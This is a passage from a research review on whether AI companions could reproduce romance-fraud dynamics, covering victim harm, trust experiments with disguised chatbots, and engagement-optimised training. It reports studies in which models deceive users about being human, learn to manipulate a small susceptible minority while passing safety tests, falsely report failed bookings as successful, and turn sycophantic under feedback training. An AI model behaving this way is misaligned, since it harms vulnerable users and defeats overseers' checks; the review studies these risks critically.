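Some of the mechanisms would carry over less well to AI companions. A near win requires a goal that keeps slipping out of reach, such as a first meeting, and a companion available at any hour offers nothing quite like that. Sunk costs could still matter if users felt they had invested months of conversation. Whitty's finding also dates from before romance baiting became widespread. Victims who can see their supposed profits growing on a screen have a more obvious financial reason to stay.

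### Losing the money and the partner together

When victims discover the fraud, they lose the partner as well as the money, which Whitty and Buchanan call a "double hit". The end of the relationship devastated most of the victims they interviewed, including those who had lost no money, and many compared it to a death. Most felt depressed, and a few had considered suicide. Some were still traumatised about three years later. Those who had performed sexual acts on camera described the experience as sexual abuse.

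Other frauds can cause serious distress too. *The Mental Health Impacts of Internet Scams*, a review, lists anxiety, depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and suicidality among the effects of online scams in general. *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization*, another review, notes that all types of fraud involve deception, which may harm victims psychologically. But romance fraud may be especially painful. Lazarus and colleagues describe a study of 6,609 people by Modic and Anderson (2015), in which romance fraud had the greatest emotional impact among a broad range of frauds.

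Whitty and Buchanan's findings conflict on whether victims who lose more money are more distressed. They report that distress was unrelated to the amount lost, though they consider their sample too small for counting responses. In their earlier surveys, distress rose with losses (a correlation of about 0.40). People who had lost money rated their distress at 5.7 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.6 for people who had fallen for a scammer but lost nothing. This does not prove that the financial loss caused the extra distress, because the people who sent the most money may also have been the most attached.

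The interviews may exaggerate how badly the fraud affects people who lose no money, since Whitty sought out people who already felt like victims. In the surveys, people who had lost no money most often answered that the experience had not affected them at all. Others in that group reported severe distress, and lonelier people tended to be more distressed. Loneliness may therefore be a better predictor of how much a fraud hurts people than of who falls for it.

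Other people's reactions often added to the harm. One interviewee, Betty, hid the fraud from her children because she had lost their inheritance. When she told them some of what had happened, they stopped speaking to her. Another woman's daughter asked how she could have given so much to a stranger when she could have bought each of her children a house. Several victims went to the media to raise awareness of the crime, and some were ridiculed. Counselling often failed because the counsellors had never heard of the crime.

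Most interviewees blamed themselves. Carter thinks public warnings contribute to this by presenting fraud as something any careful person can spot. Someone who then falls for it feels they have failed at a simple task.

Nearly everyone in these studies had already recognised the fraud, so researchers know much more about the harm of finding out than about the harm of the relationship while it lasted. Victims could fall into debt, become anxious and lose friends before they discovered the fraud, but the humiliation and much of the grief came afterwards. A user who has always known that a companion is software does not make the same discovery, although they can lose the companion in other ways.

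### Attachment after discovery

Victims often remained attached after learning the truth. After the police told one heterosexual man that his girlfriend was really a male criminal, he still missed "the person that has been created". Two interviewees said they would pay to continue a relationship they knew was false.

Whitty and Buchanan found that most victims struggled to separate the criminal from the invented partner. A woman called Rose knew that the photographs were stolen, but when she reread the emails, she still pictured the man in the photographs writing them. She tracked him down and sent him unwelcome romantic messages. Other victims fell in love with the police officers handling their cases. Martina, the interviewee who seemed to be coping best, had help from her children, who told her to picture someone unattractive whenever she thought of her supposed partner.

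Offenders take advantage of this lingering attachment. Some confess to the fraud but claim they fell in love with the victim along the way. Others pose as police officers who can recover the money for a fee. After the police told a woman called Vera about the fraud, she bought the offender a webcam and kept talking to him. She first said she wanted her money back, but then admitted that she cared about him and was afraid of being alone. In a later interview, she said she intended to send him more money.

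Whitty found that most victims whom the police had told about the fraud went back to it or fell into a new one. One man had fallen for more than 40 frauds. The true proportion may be lower, because some interviewees came to Whitty through a law enforcement agency, which may deal mainly with serious cases.

Knowing that a partner is not real therefore does not necessarily end an existing attachment. Studies of romance fraud cannot show whether that knowledge would prevent an attachment from forming, because victims believed the partner was real before they learned the truth.

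## Whether a chatbot's conversation can earn trust and compliance

Romance fraudsters win their victims' trust to get money. A chatbot gains nothing when someone pays, so it is not obvious that its conversation could earn the same trust, or that people would then do what it asked. Gressel and colleagues tested this in an experiment for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, which also includes their interviews with scam-compound insiders.

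### The seven-day experiment

The researchers recruited volunteers through a university and its networks and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a member of the university's staff and the other was a language model, but the volunteers believed both were human. Twenty-two people from 12 countries finished the week.

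Both partners followed a seven-day plan that the researchers had based on scammers' playbooks and victims' chats, though they kept the conversation platonic. The model's character began with everyday subjects such as food, work and childhood memories. On day four it claimed to be ill, which invited sympathy, and on day five it mentioned helping a friend improve a productivity app. On day seven it asked the volunteer to install and review that app, while the human partner asked the volunteer to install a puzzle app. Both apps were harmless. Mentioning the productivity app two days before the request is a mild version of the "set-up" that Carter found in real frauds.

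The volunteers then rated both partners on several trust questionnaires, which the researchers averaged into an overall score.

| Measure | Example of what it asks | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Could you confide in this partner? | 0.004 | 0.70 |
| Connection | Did talking to them make you feel less lonely? | 0.020 | 0.54 |
| Reliability | Could you count on them to keep promises? | 0.076 | 0.40 |
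| Online trust | Were you comfortable sharing personal details? | 0.085 | 0.39 |
| Overall trust | Average of the above | 0.007 | 0.64 |

The model scored higher on every measure, although the differences in reliability and online trust were not statistically significant. Gressel and colleagues label the effect sizes *r*, but the numbers fit the p-values only if they are Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If so, the effect on emotional trust is fairly large. The effect on reliability is smaller, and 22 people are too few to show whether it is real.

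Volunteers were also more likely to comply with the model's request than with the human partner's. Of the 22 volunteers, 46% (about 10) installed the model's app and 18% (about 4) installed the human partner's. Volunteers typically sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model, although the daily minimum was the same for both partners. One called the model's character "a very good listener", and another found the conversations "almost addictive".

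### Weaknesses in the result

The evidence on trust is stronger than the evidence on compliance. Gressel and colleagues call the difference in compliance significant but report no test of it. Every volunteer received both requests, so whether the difference is significant depends on how many people installed both apps. An exact McNemar test, which compares paired yes-or-no answers, gives a p-value of 0.03 if all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the model's, and at least 0.07 if any of them did not.

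The two requests also differed in that reviewing an app a friend has been working on is a favour, while a puzzle app is a pastime. Some people would want one and not the other. The researchers could have swapped the apps for half the volunteers to separate the effect of the partner from the effect of the app.

The human partners in the experiment had received only six hours of training, and a scammer with months of practice might have done much better. The model also sent a message after long silences, so some of its advantage may have come from persistence. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted fraud, nevertheless treats the 46% and 18% as direct evidence that AI already outperforms human operators at building trust over time.

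Of the 32 people who started the main study, 10 withdrew. The researchers attribute this to lack of time or interest and say it was unrelated to the study, but people who lost interest may well have found the conversations dull or odd. If all ten had stayed and refused both requests, the compliance rates would have been 31% and 13%.

After learning that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. The researchers attribute this to hindsight bias, saying volunteers reinterpreted oddities they had earlier explained away. Choosing between two partners is also much easier than becoming suspicious unprompted. However, some volunteers had doubts during the week. One wondered whether such kind replies could come from a person, asked, and accepted the denial. If doubts like this were common, the volunteers were less thoroughly deceived than the researchers intended,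 and they kept trusting the AI despite some suspicion.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about real relationships. Volunteers had to talk for 15 minutes a day, so it cannot show whether they would have kept coming back by choice. They also knew they were in a university study, where installing an app is safer than it would be at a stranger's request, and the app was free. No comparison group received the request on day one, so it is impossible to tell how much the week of conversation added to compliance.

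### What the experiment means for AI companions

Volunteers felt more able to confide in the model than in a human following a similar plan, even though the model had no stake in whether anyone installed the app. This answers one objection to comparing companions with romance fraud, that only someone with something to gain could win a person's confidence in this way. The higher compliance rate suggests that this trust can also lead people to comply with a request.

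But the researchers wrote the plan, chose the request and gave the model a false identity. The experiment therefore cannot show that staged escalation would arise if nobody planned it, or that people would trust a chatbot if they knew it was one. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with participants who were told they were talking to a chatbot, though other studies have tested parts of the question.

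*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on disclosure. In the study, 492 students in Germany spent about 15 minutes trading answers to a series of questions with a partner. The partner's answers came either from real students or from a language model playing fictional ones. Some participants believed their partner was human and others believed it was an AI, regardless of which it was.

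When discussing emotional questions, students who believed they had a human partner felt closer to the model than to the real students (4.48 against 3.85 on a nine-point scale). Small talk showed no significant difference. Believing that the partner was an AI lowered average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, but closeness still rose by about one point over the conversation, compared with 1.2 points when students thought the partner was human. Knowing that a partner is artificial therefore did not stop people from starting to feel close to it, although a quarter of an hour is far too short to show lasting attachment.

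The study also gives some reason to doubt that the model in the seven-day experiment won trust by listening well. Kleinert and colleagues collected all the partners' answers in advance, so their model could not respond to anything a student wrote. Its answers contained more self-disclosure, which the researchers measured by counting words about the self, emotions and social life, and students felt closer to partners who disclosed more. That link is only a correlation, and the emotional conversations drew on just 12 sets of answers. Still, the link fits the role that invented confidences play in grooming.

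People can keep growing closer to a chatbot over several days, even when they know it is a chatbot. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They felt a little closer to it after each session and became slightly more willing to take its advice. Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations did not make people feel closer to it. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so some of the increase may reflect participants getting used to the task and the questionnaires.

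How a chatbot expresses warmth seems to matter. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), people felt closer to a warmer chatbot, and also to a more competent one. But in *CompanionSim* (2026), people who rated simulated companion conversations liked and trusted a chatbot less when it claimed to have a relationship with the user. Early declarations of love, which are common in romance fraud, might therefore put off people who know they are talking to software. However, the raters had no history with the chatbots, and someone who has talked to a companion for months may react differently.

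### From trust to compliance

Someone can feel close to a chatbot without doing what it asks. Gressel and colleagues do not report whether the volunteers who trusted a partner most were the ones who installed its app. Their evidence for a link between trust and compliance is that the model did better on average at earning both.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI that used manipulative tactics, such as flattery or favouring a brand, to steer them. Participants who received no warnings followed 72% of the steered recommendations. Across the whole sample, people with more trust in AI complied more, but the correlation was only 0.22, so trust accounted for about 5% of the variation in compliance. Participants flagged human-like claims, such as having feelings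 or memories, more often than any other tactic, yet still followed 73% of the recommendations that came with them.

People may also comply with a chatbot they distrust. In a study of cybersecurity advice, *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), most participants who distrusted a chatbot still followed at least one set of its bad instructions. One noticed that the advice had got worse but left a device unencrypted anyway. Another said they would not have known where to start without the chatbot. Having no obvious alternative may be enough to make people comply, and this could apply to a lonely person with nobody else to talk to.

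Many more people report following a chatbot's advice after very little contact. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for 20 minutes. The researchers told them it was an AI and that they should treat its advice with caution. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice, compared with 60% of those who had talked about hobbies. People were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice.

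These figures show that a chatbot can influence what people do even when they know it is a chatbot, but they are weak evidence about the ask. Participants reported their own behaviour, and the advice was meant to help them. Someone who sees a doctor on a chatbot's suggestion might not buy an upgrade because a companion asked them to. The high rate after a single conversation also suggests that people don't need a relationship with a chatbot to follow its ordinary advice. A relationship would matter most for requests that people would otherwise refuse, which this study did not test.

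Sales are a closer parallel, and disclosure affected them much more than it affected closeness. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Luo and colleagues in which telling customers that the seller was an AI cut purchase rates by more than 79%. Perhaps people are quicker to refuse an AI when money is at stake. But a customer has no relationship to protect with an unfamiliar seller, so the effect might be much smaller for someone who has confided in a companion for weeks.

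A chatbot can also get personal information from people who know it is a chatbot. According to King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), chatbots built for this purpose got users to reveal up to 12.5 times more of it. As in the seven-day experiment, though, people had set the chatbots' goal in advance.

A few findings suggest that a model can move towards intimacy without such a goal. Kleinert and colleagues asked their model to invent six students and answer the questions as those students would. Without being told to be open or emotional, it disclosed more than real students did, though the questions were designed to create closeness. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that their chatbot sometimes made conversations more emotional. They treated this as a fault and changed the chatbot's instructions before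 the main study, so their results do not show where this might have led over five days.

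## How training for retention could produce escalation that nobody planned

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided how the chatbot should behave and did not train it on whether people came back. A company with a live product can train its chatbot on that. Engagement optimisation means training or selecting a system so that users talk longer or return more often. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) gives an early and unusually detailed account of it. Irvine and colleagues tested their method on Chai Research's app, where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Their language models are long out of date, but later systems still use parts of the method.

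### Two measures of engagement

Mean conversation length is the average number of messages that users send in a session:

mean conversation length = total user messages ÷ number of sessions

Day-30 retention is the share of new users who use the chatbot on the thirtieth day after their first conversation:

day-30 retention = users active on day 30 ÷ users who started

If 1,000 people try a chatbot and 100 of them talk to it on day 30, its day-30 retention is 10%. Irvine and colleagues write that raising retention is often a company's main goal. But retention is slow and expensive to measure, because the same people have to use the same chatbot for a month. The researchers could measure conversation length in only about twelve hours, so they used it to find promising versions and saved the month-long tests for those.

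### From user behaviour to a score

To train a chatbot to be engaging, a company needs examples of engaging and dull replies. Paying people to label them is expensive, so Irvine and colleagues took the labels from what users did next. They counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. In a conversation with N replies, numbered i = 1 to N, each reply gets a label y:

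y = 1 if i ≤ N − K

y = 0 if i > N − K

With N = 10 and K = 2, the first eight replies count as engaging and the last two do not. (The paper's formula gives reply N − K + 1 both labels, but the definition in words makes it a 0.) Setting K to 2 worked better than setting it to 1, and raising it above 2 did not help.

The researchers then trained a reward model, a model that scores replies, on millions of labelled examples. Its score for a reply r is an estimated probability:

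R(r) = P(y = 1, given r and the conversation so far)

R(r) estimates how likely the user is to send at least K more messages if the chatbot sends r now. When a user writes something, the chatbot drafts several replies, the reward model scores them, and the app sends the highest-scoring one. Researchers call this best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of candidate replies. Chai's tests mostly used four candidates.

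Suppose a user writes late at night that work was awful again and that they ought to get some sleep. The chatbot drafts four replies, and the reward model scores them with K = 2.

| Candidate reply | R(r) |
|---|---|
| "Sleep well. I hope tomorrow is easier." | 0.22 |
| "That sounds hard. Work can be stressful." | 0.41 |
| "What happened? Was it your manager again?" | 0.68 |
| "Stay a little longer. I've missed you all day." | 0.74 |

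The app sends the fourth reply, though nobody wrote a rule about keeping tired people awake. The score only predicts whether two more messages will follow, so it is the same whether the user stays out of interest or out of guilt. Without the fourth reply, the app would have sent the third, which a good friend might also have written.

The labels are crude, since people also stop talking for reasons unrelated to the replies. Over millions of conversations, these interruptions should affect good and bad replies about equally. But a reply that succeeds in helping someone end a conversation will nearly always be among the last two, which the rule labels as failures.

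Best-of-N sampling leaves the chatbot unchanged and only chooses among replies it would sometimes have produced anyway, but it can make rare replies much more common. If one draft in a hundred tries to make the user feel guilty about leaving, about 4% of sets of four drafts will contain one, and about 15% of sets of sixteen. If the reward model scores such drafts highly, users will see them at those rates instead of 1% of the time.

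### What the live tests found

Irvine and colleagues randomly assigned users to the same chatbot with or without a reward model. According to their summary, the reward model made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. They present the retention gain as a result of the longer conversations, but the two figures come from different tests. In the month-long test, conversations with the version that retained the most users were only 17% longer than with the baseline.

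That test compared three reward models. The first predicted whether the user would continue, the second whether the user would accept the reply rather than press a button for a different one, and the third whether both would happen.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
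| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so a 30% increase would turn a retention rate of 10% into 13%. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest effect on retention. Avoiding replies that users disliked brought back about twice as many extra users as that model did, which suggests that much of the gain in retention came from a better product. Engagement also depends on things other than wording. Conversations became 3% shorter when the researchers added a one-second delay to each reply.

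The advantage in retention also grew over the month. This could happen if users were slowly becoming attached, or if slightly fewer people got bored each day. The test shows that engagement optimisation can work, but provides little evidence about whether it harms anyone.

### Rewarding the next reply

Chai's labels depended only on the next couple of user messages, so the training did not reward a reply for making the user more attached a week later.

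Training that scores replies only by their effect on the next few messages could still produce escalation, because each reply depends on the conversation so far. Suppose that a slightly warmer reply is slightly more likely to get an answer. The user responds with something more personal, and the highest-scoring reply to that is warmer still. After a few hundred exchanges, the conversation may have become very intimate.

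*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for one part of this process. The paper describes how Meta developed the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers found that a chatbot tends to copy the style of earlier messages in a conversation, and that training can amplify the habit. In one experiment, they removed all emojis from the reward model's input so that it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, which they attribute to emojis in the conversation histories. Intimacy might build up in a similar way, but they did not test that.

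Training for short-term results is a poor explanation for patience like that of the offender who waited more than a year before asking for money. A chatbot rewarded only for the next two messages would have to learn such patience by accident.

### Choosing between whole models

A company can also give several versions of a chatbot to different groups of users and keep the version that retains the most people. Suppose one version happens to build attachment slowly, and more of its users are still returning in week four. The company would keep that version even though no label or score referred to attachment, and it might know only that retention rose.

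A small minority of users could decide the result of a retention test. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 new users, 20 are unusually prone to dependence. With version A, 10% of both types of user are still active on day 30, which makes 98 ordinary users and 2 susceptible ones. Version B keeps the same number of ordinary users but 14 of the susceptible ones, for a total of 112 instead of 100. With 10,000 users testing each version, that 12% improvement would be statistically significant, but the overall figure would not show that the whole gain came from 2% of users.

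Meta combined short-sighted training with selection between whole models. Nie and colleagues trained each version to improve only its next reply to a fixed conversation. They mainly used a reward model based on trained annotators' judgements of which replies were more engaging. They then compared the new version with the current one in a seven-day test on real users, measuring breadth, roughly the share of days on which a user chatted, and depth, the total use among people who used the chatbot at all. Seven of the eight versions Meta deployed after the July 2024 launch improved engagement, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

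The exception shows why companies test whole models instead of trusting their reward models. In version 12, a reward model scored the new replies higher about 71% of the time, more often than for the successful versions. Yet depth fell by 2.9%, because the chatbot had become good at writing replies that scored well without pleasing users.

These gains, such as the 1.7% rise in breadth from letting users ask for pictures, do not show that anyone became more attached. The researchers also tracked many features of the replies, including length, tone and emojis, so they had some information about what they were choosing. But they could track only the features they thought of, and a seven-day test would miss a bond that took a month to form.

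### What staged escalation would need

For staged escalation to emerge without a plan, a system would need memory, variation and long-term feedback.

A companion needs memory to treat someone who has used it for a month differently from a newcomer. Chai's reward model received only the last 256 tokens of a conversation (tokens are words or parts of words), roughly 200 words, so it usually could not have distinguished the two. Many products now keep notes on earlier conversations, but Akbulut and colleagues found that memory does not guarantee closeness.

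Variation matters because selection can only favour behaviour that some candidate already shows. Chai compared three reward models in a month-long test, and Meta deployed eight versions in about nine months. With so few candidates, behaviour as detailed as a scam compound's day-by-day script is unlikely to turn up by chance. A simple tendency to become more intimate as a relationship continues is much more likely. Language models may well have this tendency before any engagement optimisation, because they learn from human writing, in which people who keep talking often grow closer. Chai had also trained its chatbot on novels, after finding that ordinary conversations made it bland.

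Finally, the system needs feedback that arrives late enough to reflect attachment and that rewards whatever produced that attachment. Day-30 retention can provide this for a whole model, but it does not show which of thousands of replies led a user to stay. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), another account of work at Meta, says that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model than immediate reactions, and leaves training on retention for future work.

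Commercial chatbots have had each of these three things at some point, but it is less clear whether any one product has combined them for long enough to matter.

### A model that learned whom to manipulate

A chatbot might also learn to manipulate people if they reward it for doing so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on those ratings.

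In one setting, users discussed a problem as they might with a therapist, and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged harmful behavior, such as drug use or violence. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging that behavior. In another setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed and they could not see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

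The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that most users rewarded sound advice and only a minority rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else sound advice. It distinguished the two groups by cues in each user's background information, such as signs of gullibility or overdependence on the chatbot. The result still held after the researchers removed the explicit descriptions of gullibility.

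Fraudsters screen for susceptible people and drop the rest. The model kept talking to everyone and changed its behaviour to suit each person, which could be harder to detect. A random sample of 100 conversations would include, on average, about two with susceptible users. The model trained with 2% susceptible users also scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

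The researchers tried two ways to prevent the problem. They first added ordinary safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but they improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

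The main limitation is that Williams and colleagues decided what the simulated users would reward. Their experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a weakness in users' feedback, but not how many real people have such a weakness. They argue that the 2% result makes this less important, since a few such people would be enough for a model to learn to do so. Their argument is reasonable but assumes that real people's messages reveal their susceptibility as clearly as the simulated backgrounds did.

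The model was also small by current standards, although the researchers found similar effects in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The most important limitation for studying staged escalation is that each conversation lasted only one or two turns. The researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, but it was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to target particular users without anyone planning it, but almost no evidence that it can learn to escalate gradually over a long conversation.

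### When real users gave the feedback

Han and colleagues trained a chatbot on feedback from real users of Meta AI, Meta's general assistant. Their reward model predicted whether a user would respond to a reply with a heart. When they gave the model's predictions a large weight in training, hearts became 28% more common, with the largest increases in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

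The chatbot also began saying goodbye too often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often send a heart at the end of a conversation, so the training rewarded replies that sounded like an ending. In one case, the user typed gibberish and the chatbot repeatedly said goodbye.

Nobody had planned this, which supports the idea that training on user behaviour can produce social habits that developers did not intend. But Chai's labels would encourage the opposite habit, because Chai's rule penalises farewells while Meta's rewarded them. The direction of unplanned change therefore depends heavily on which signal a company picks.

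Nie and colleagues later decided against training directly on predictions of whether a user would continue or give a thumbs-up, because these were too easy to game. Users often gave a thumbs-up near the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The researchers used the predictions only to help rank candidate replies when building training data, an approach similar to Chai's but more cautious.

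### The withdrawn version of GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawal of a version of GPT-4o is the best-known case of user feedback going wrong in a major product. The company released the update to ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the model as sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

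The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also found that the chatbot's memory of a user sometimes made the problem worse, though it had no evidence that this happened generally.

Selection between whole models also played a part. OpenAI built many candidate versions and tried a handful on some of its users. Users preferred the replies of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees quoted in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Khaleej Times), a reprint of a New York Times article. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before the launch, and it released the model because users seemed to like it.

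A company therefore chose a model partly because people came back to it, and learned only afterwards that it was too agreeable. This is close to the mechanism described above, except that return visits were measured over days rather than a month. The model was too agreeable from the start and was in full use for only about three days before the company began withdrawing it, so this is not a case of staged escalation. The update also cannot explain everything, because according to another reprint of the article, in The Star (2025), OpenAI's leaders were already receiving strange emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

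In its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This might well reduce flattery that people enjoy at first and later regret. But if the company measures satisfaction by whether people keep coming back, it could also supply the long-term feedback that staged escalation needs. Asking users some weeks later whether the chatbot had been good for them would carry less of that risk, though people who have become attached may not be the best judges.

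### What companies optimise now

Companies publish little about this, and what they do publish is mixed. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said that it did not judge success by time spent or clicks, but that it did pay attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that in October OpenAI's head of product declared a "Code Orange" over competition. The company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year, and its new model, GPT-5, was not connecting with people emotionally as well as it had hoped.

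Watching how many people return is different from training a model to make them return. OpenAI has also made changes that probably made some people use its models less. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would retire GPT-4o altogether on 13 February 2026. People attached to GPT-4o complained that its successor was colder, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards to discourage the kind of relationships they had formed.

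Other developers measure success by how long users talk. *PaRT* (2025) describes a social chatbot that starts conversations and changes topics on its own initiative. The main measure in its seven-day live test was average conversation length, which rose 22%, from about five minutes to six.

The most direct recent example of selection by retention comes from Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to study Ash's conversations and propose new versions of its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. In each of eight rounds, they tested the candidates on real users for about 48 hours and kept the one with the best next-day retention, or the existing prompt if none did better. Picking the best performer each time exaggerates the gains, because its result is often partly luck. After correcting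 for this, the researchers estimate that retention rose by 13% in total (plausible range 4% to 23%).

Retention and restraint are evidently compatible, at least in a product whose users came for help with their mental health. Ash's final prompt was selected by retention, yet it instructs the chatbot never to take a conversation emotionally deeper than the user has chosen, and to stop asking questions when a user sets a boundary. One of the most clearly successful changes was an instruction to be honest rather than agreeable.

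Several features of the process may have pushed it in this direction. Clinicians reviewed every candidate before users saw it, and automatic checks blocked any version that became less safe or more sycophantic. In one round, the checks blocked a version even though its retention was acceptable, because 13.8% of its replies were sycophantic, compared with 2.7% for the existing prompt. Retention was also measured only to the next day, so the measure could not favour a bond that takes weeks to form. The evidence that pacing emotional depth helped retention is weak, since neither of the two changes that introduced it was clearly better than the prompt it replaced.

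Zhu and colleagues say that they would rather optimise for improvement in symptoms, but that this takes too long to measure. They defend retention partly by citing a study in which people who used Ash more also improved more. The study found only an association, and people may use a chatbot more because they are already feeling better.

### Whether anyone has seen it happen

No study has shown a chatbot's behaviour escalating week by week because its makers trained or selected it for retention. Existing studies either cover parts of the process over much shorter periods or follow users without isolating the effect of training.

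*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to describing the experience from the user's side. It draws on interviews with 18 people in the United States who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom also kept a diary for four weeks. Most had started with practical tasks such as work assignments and drifted towards personal matters so gradually that many did not notice. One participant could not remember how the shift had begun, and noticed it only when they wondered why a conversation had been so upsetting.

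Training may not have caused this escalation in how people used a chatbot. People also tell a hairdresser more after a year of appointments. Many of the participants had lost access to therapy or did not want to burden their friends, so they had their own reasons to confide in whatever was available. The researchers also recruited only people who already used chatbots for support at least once a week, so they would have missed anyone who kept using them only for practical tasks.

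To isolate the effect of training, researchers could optimise one copy of a chatbot for day-30 retention and another for something else, such as the accuracy of its answers. They would randomly assign new users to the copies and compare the replies each user received in the first week with those the same user received later. If training for retention causes escalation, the replies should become more intimate or more demanding over time, and faster in the copy optimised for retention. Companies already run most of this experiment. Chai randomly assigned new users to different versions for thirty days, and could have started by comparing early and late replies to the users who stayed.

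## Whether users of relationship-seeking AI become dependent

Training a chatbot for retention may make it warmer, which matters much more if warmth makes people dependent. Between April and June 2025, Kirk and colleagues tested this in two trials with a total of 3,534 UK adults. They set the chatbot's warmth themselves instead of letting user behaviour shape it.

### Setting the level of warmth

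The trials used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose inner workings researchers can modify. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a series of layers. Kirk and colleagues collected thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one distant, and used them to train a "steering vector". This is another list of numbers, which they added to the activations at one of the middle layers:

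steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ controls the strength and direction of the change in the model's behavior. A positive λ makes the model friendlier, more emotional and more likely to talk about itself. A negative λ makes it cold and formal, and λ = 0 leaves it unchanged. The researchers made five versions, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

The researchers steered the model instead of telling it to be warm because users can persuade a chatbot to drop such an instruction. In a simulated test, users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation. Models that had only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

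However, the vector increased sycophancy as well as warmth. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trials used. The warm versions therefore probably flattered people more, and the trials cannot separate the effects of warmth and flattery.

In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one version of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person's version, the subject of the conversations (emotional topics or UK policy), and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In the second trial, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials, so comparisons between four weeks of use and one session are less reliable than comparisons within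 either trial.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues looked for dependence by measuring liking, wanting and health separately.

After each conversation, people rated how likeable and engaging the chatbot was on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the warm versions (λ above zero) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (λ below zero). By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of this change came from people growing fonder of the cold versions. People tired of the warm versions only slightly, with ratings falling by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month. They never found the warm versions more helpful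 than the cold ones.

The main measure of wanting was separation distress, which was how sad people said they were at the end of each week that the week's conversations were over. Users of the warm versions scored 6 points higher on average. Distress rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warm ones. People also felt less understood by the chatbot over time, and this feeling declined faster with the warm versions. In a good friendship, the sense of being understood would probably grow along with the attachment.

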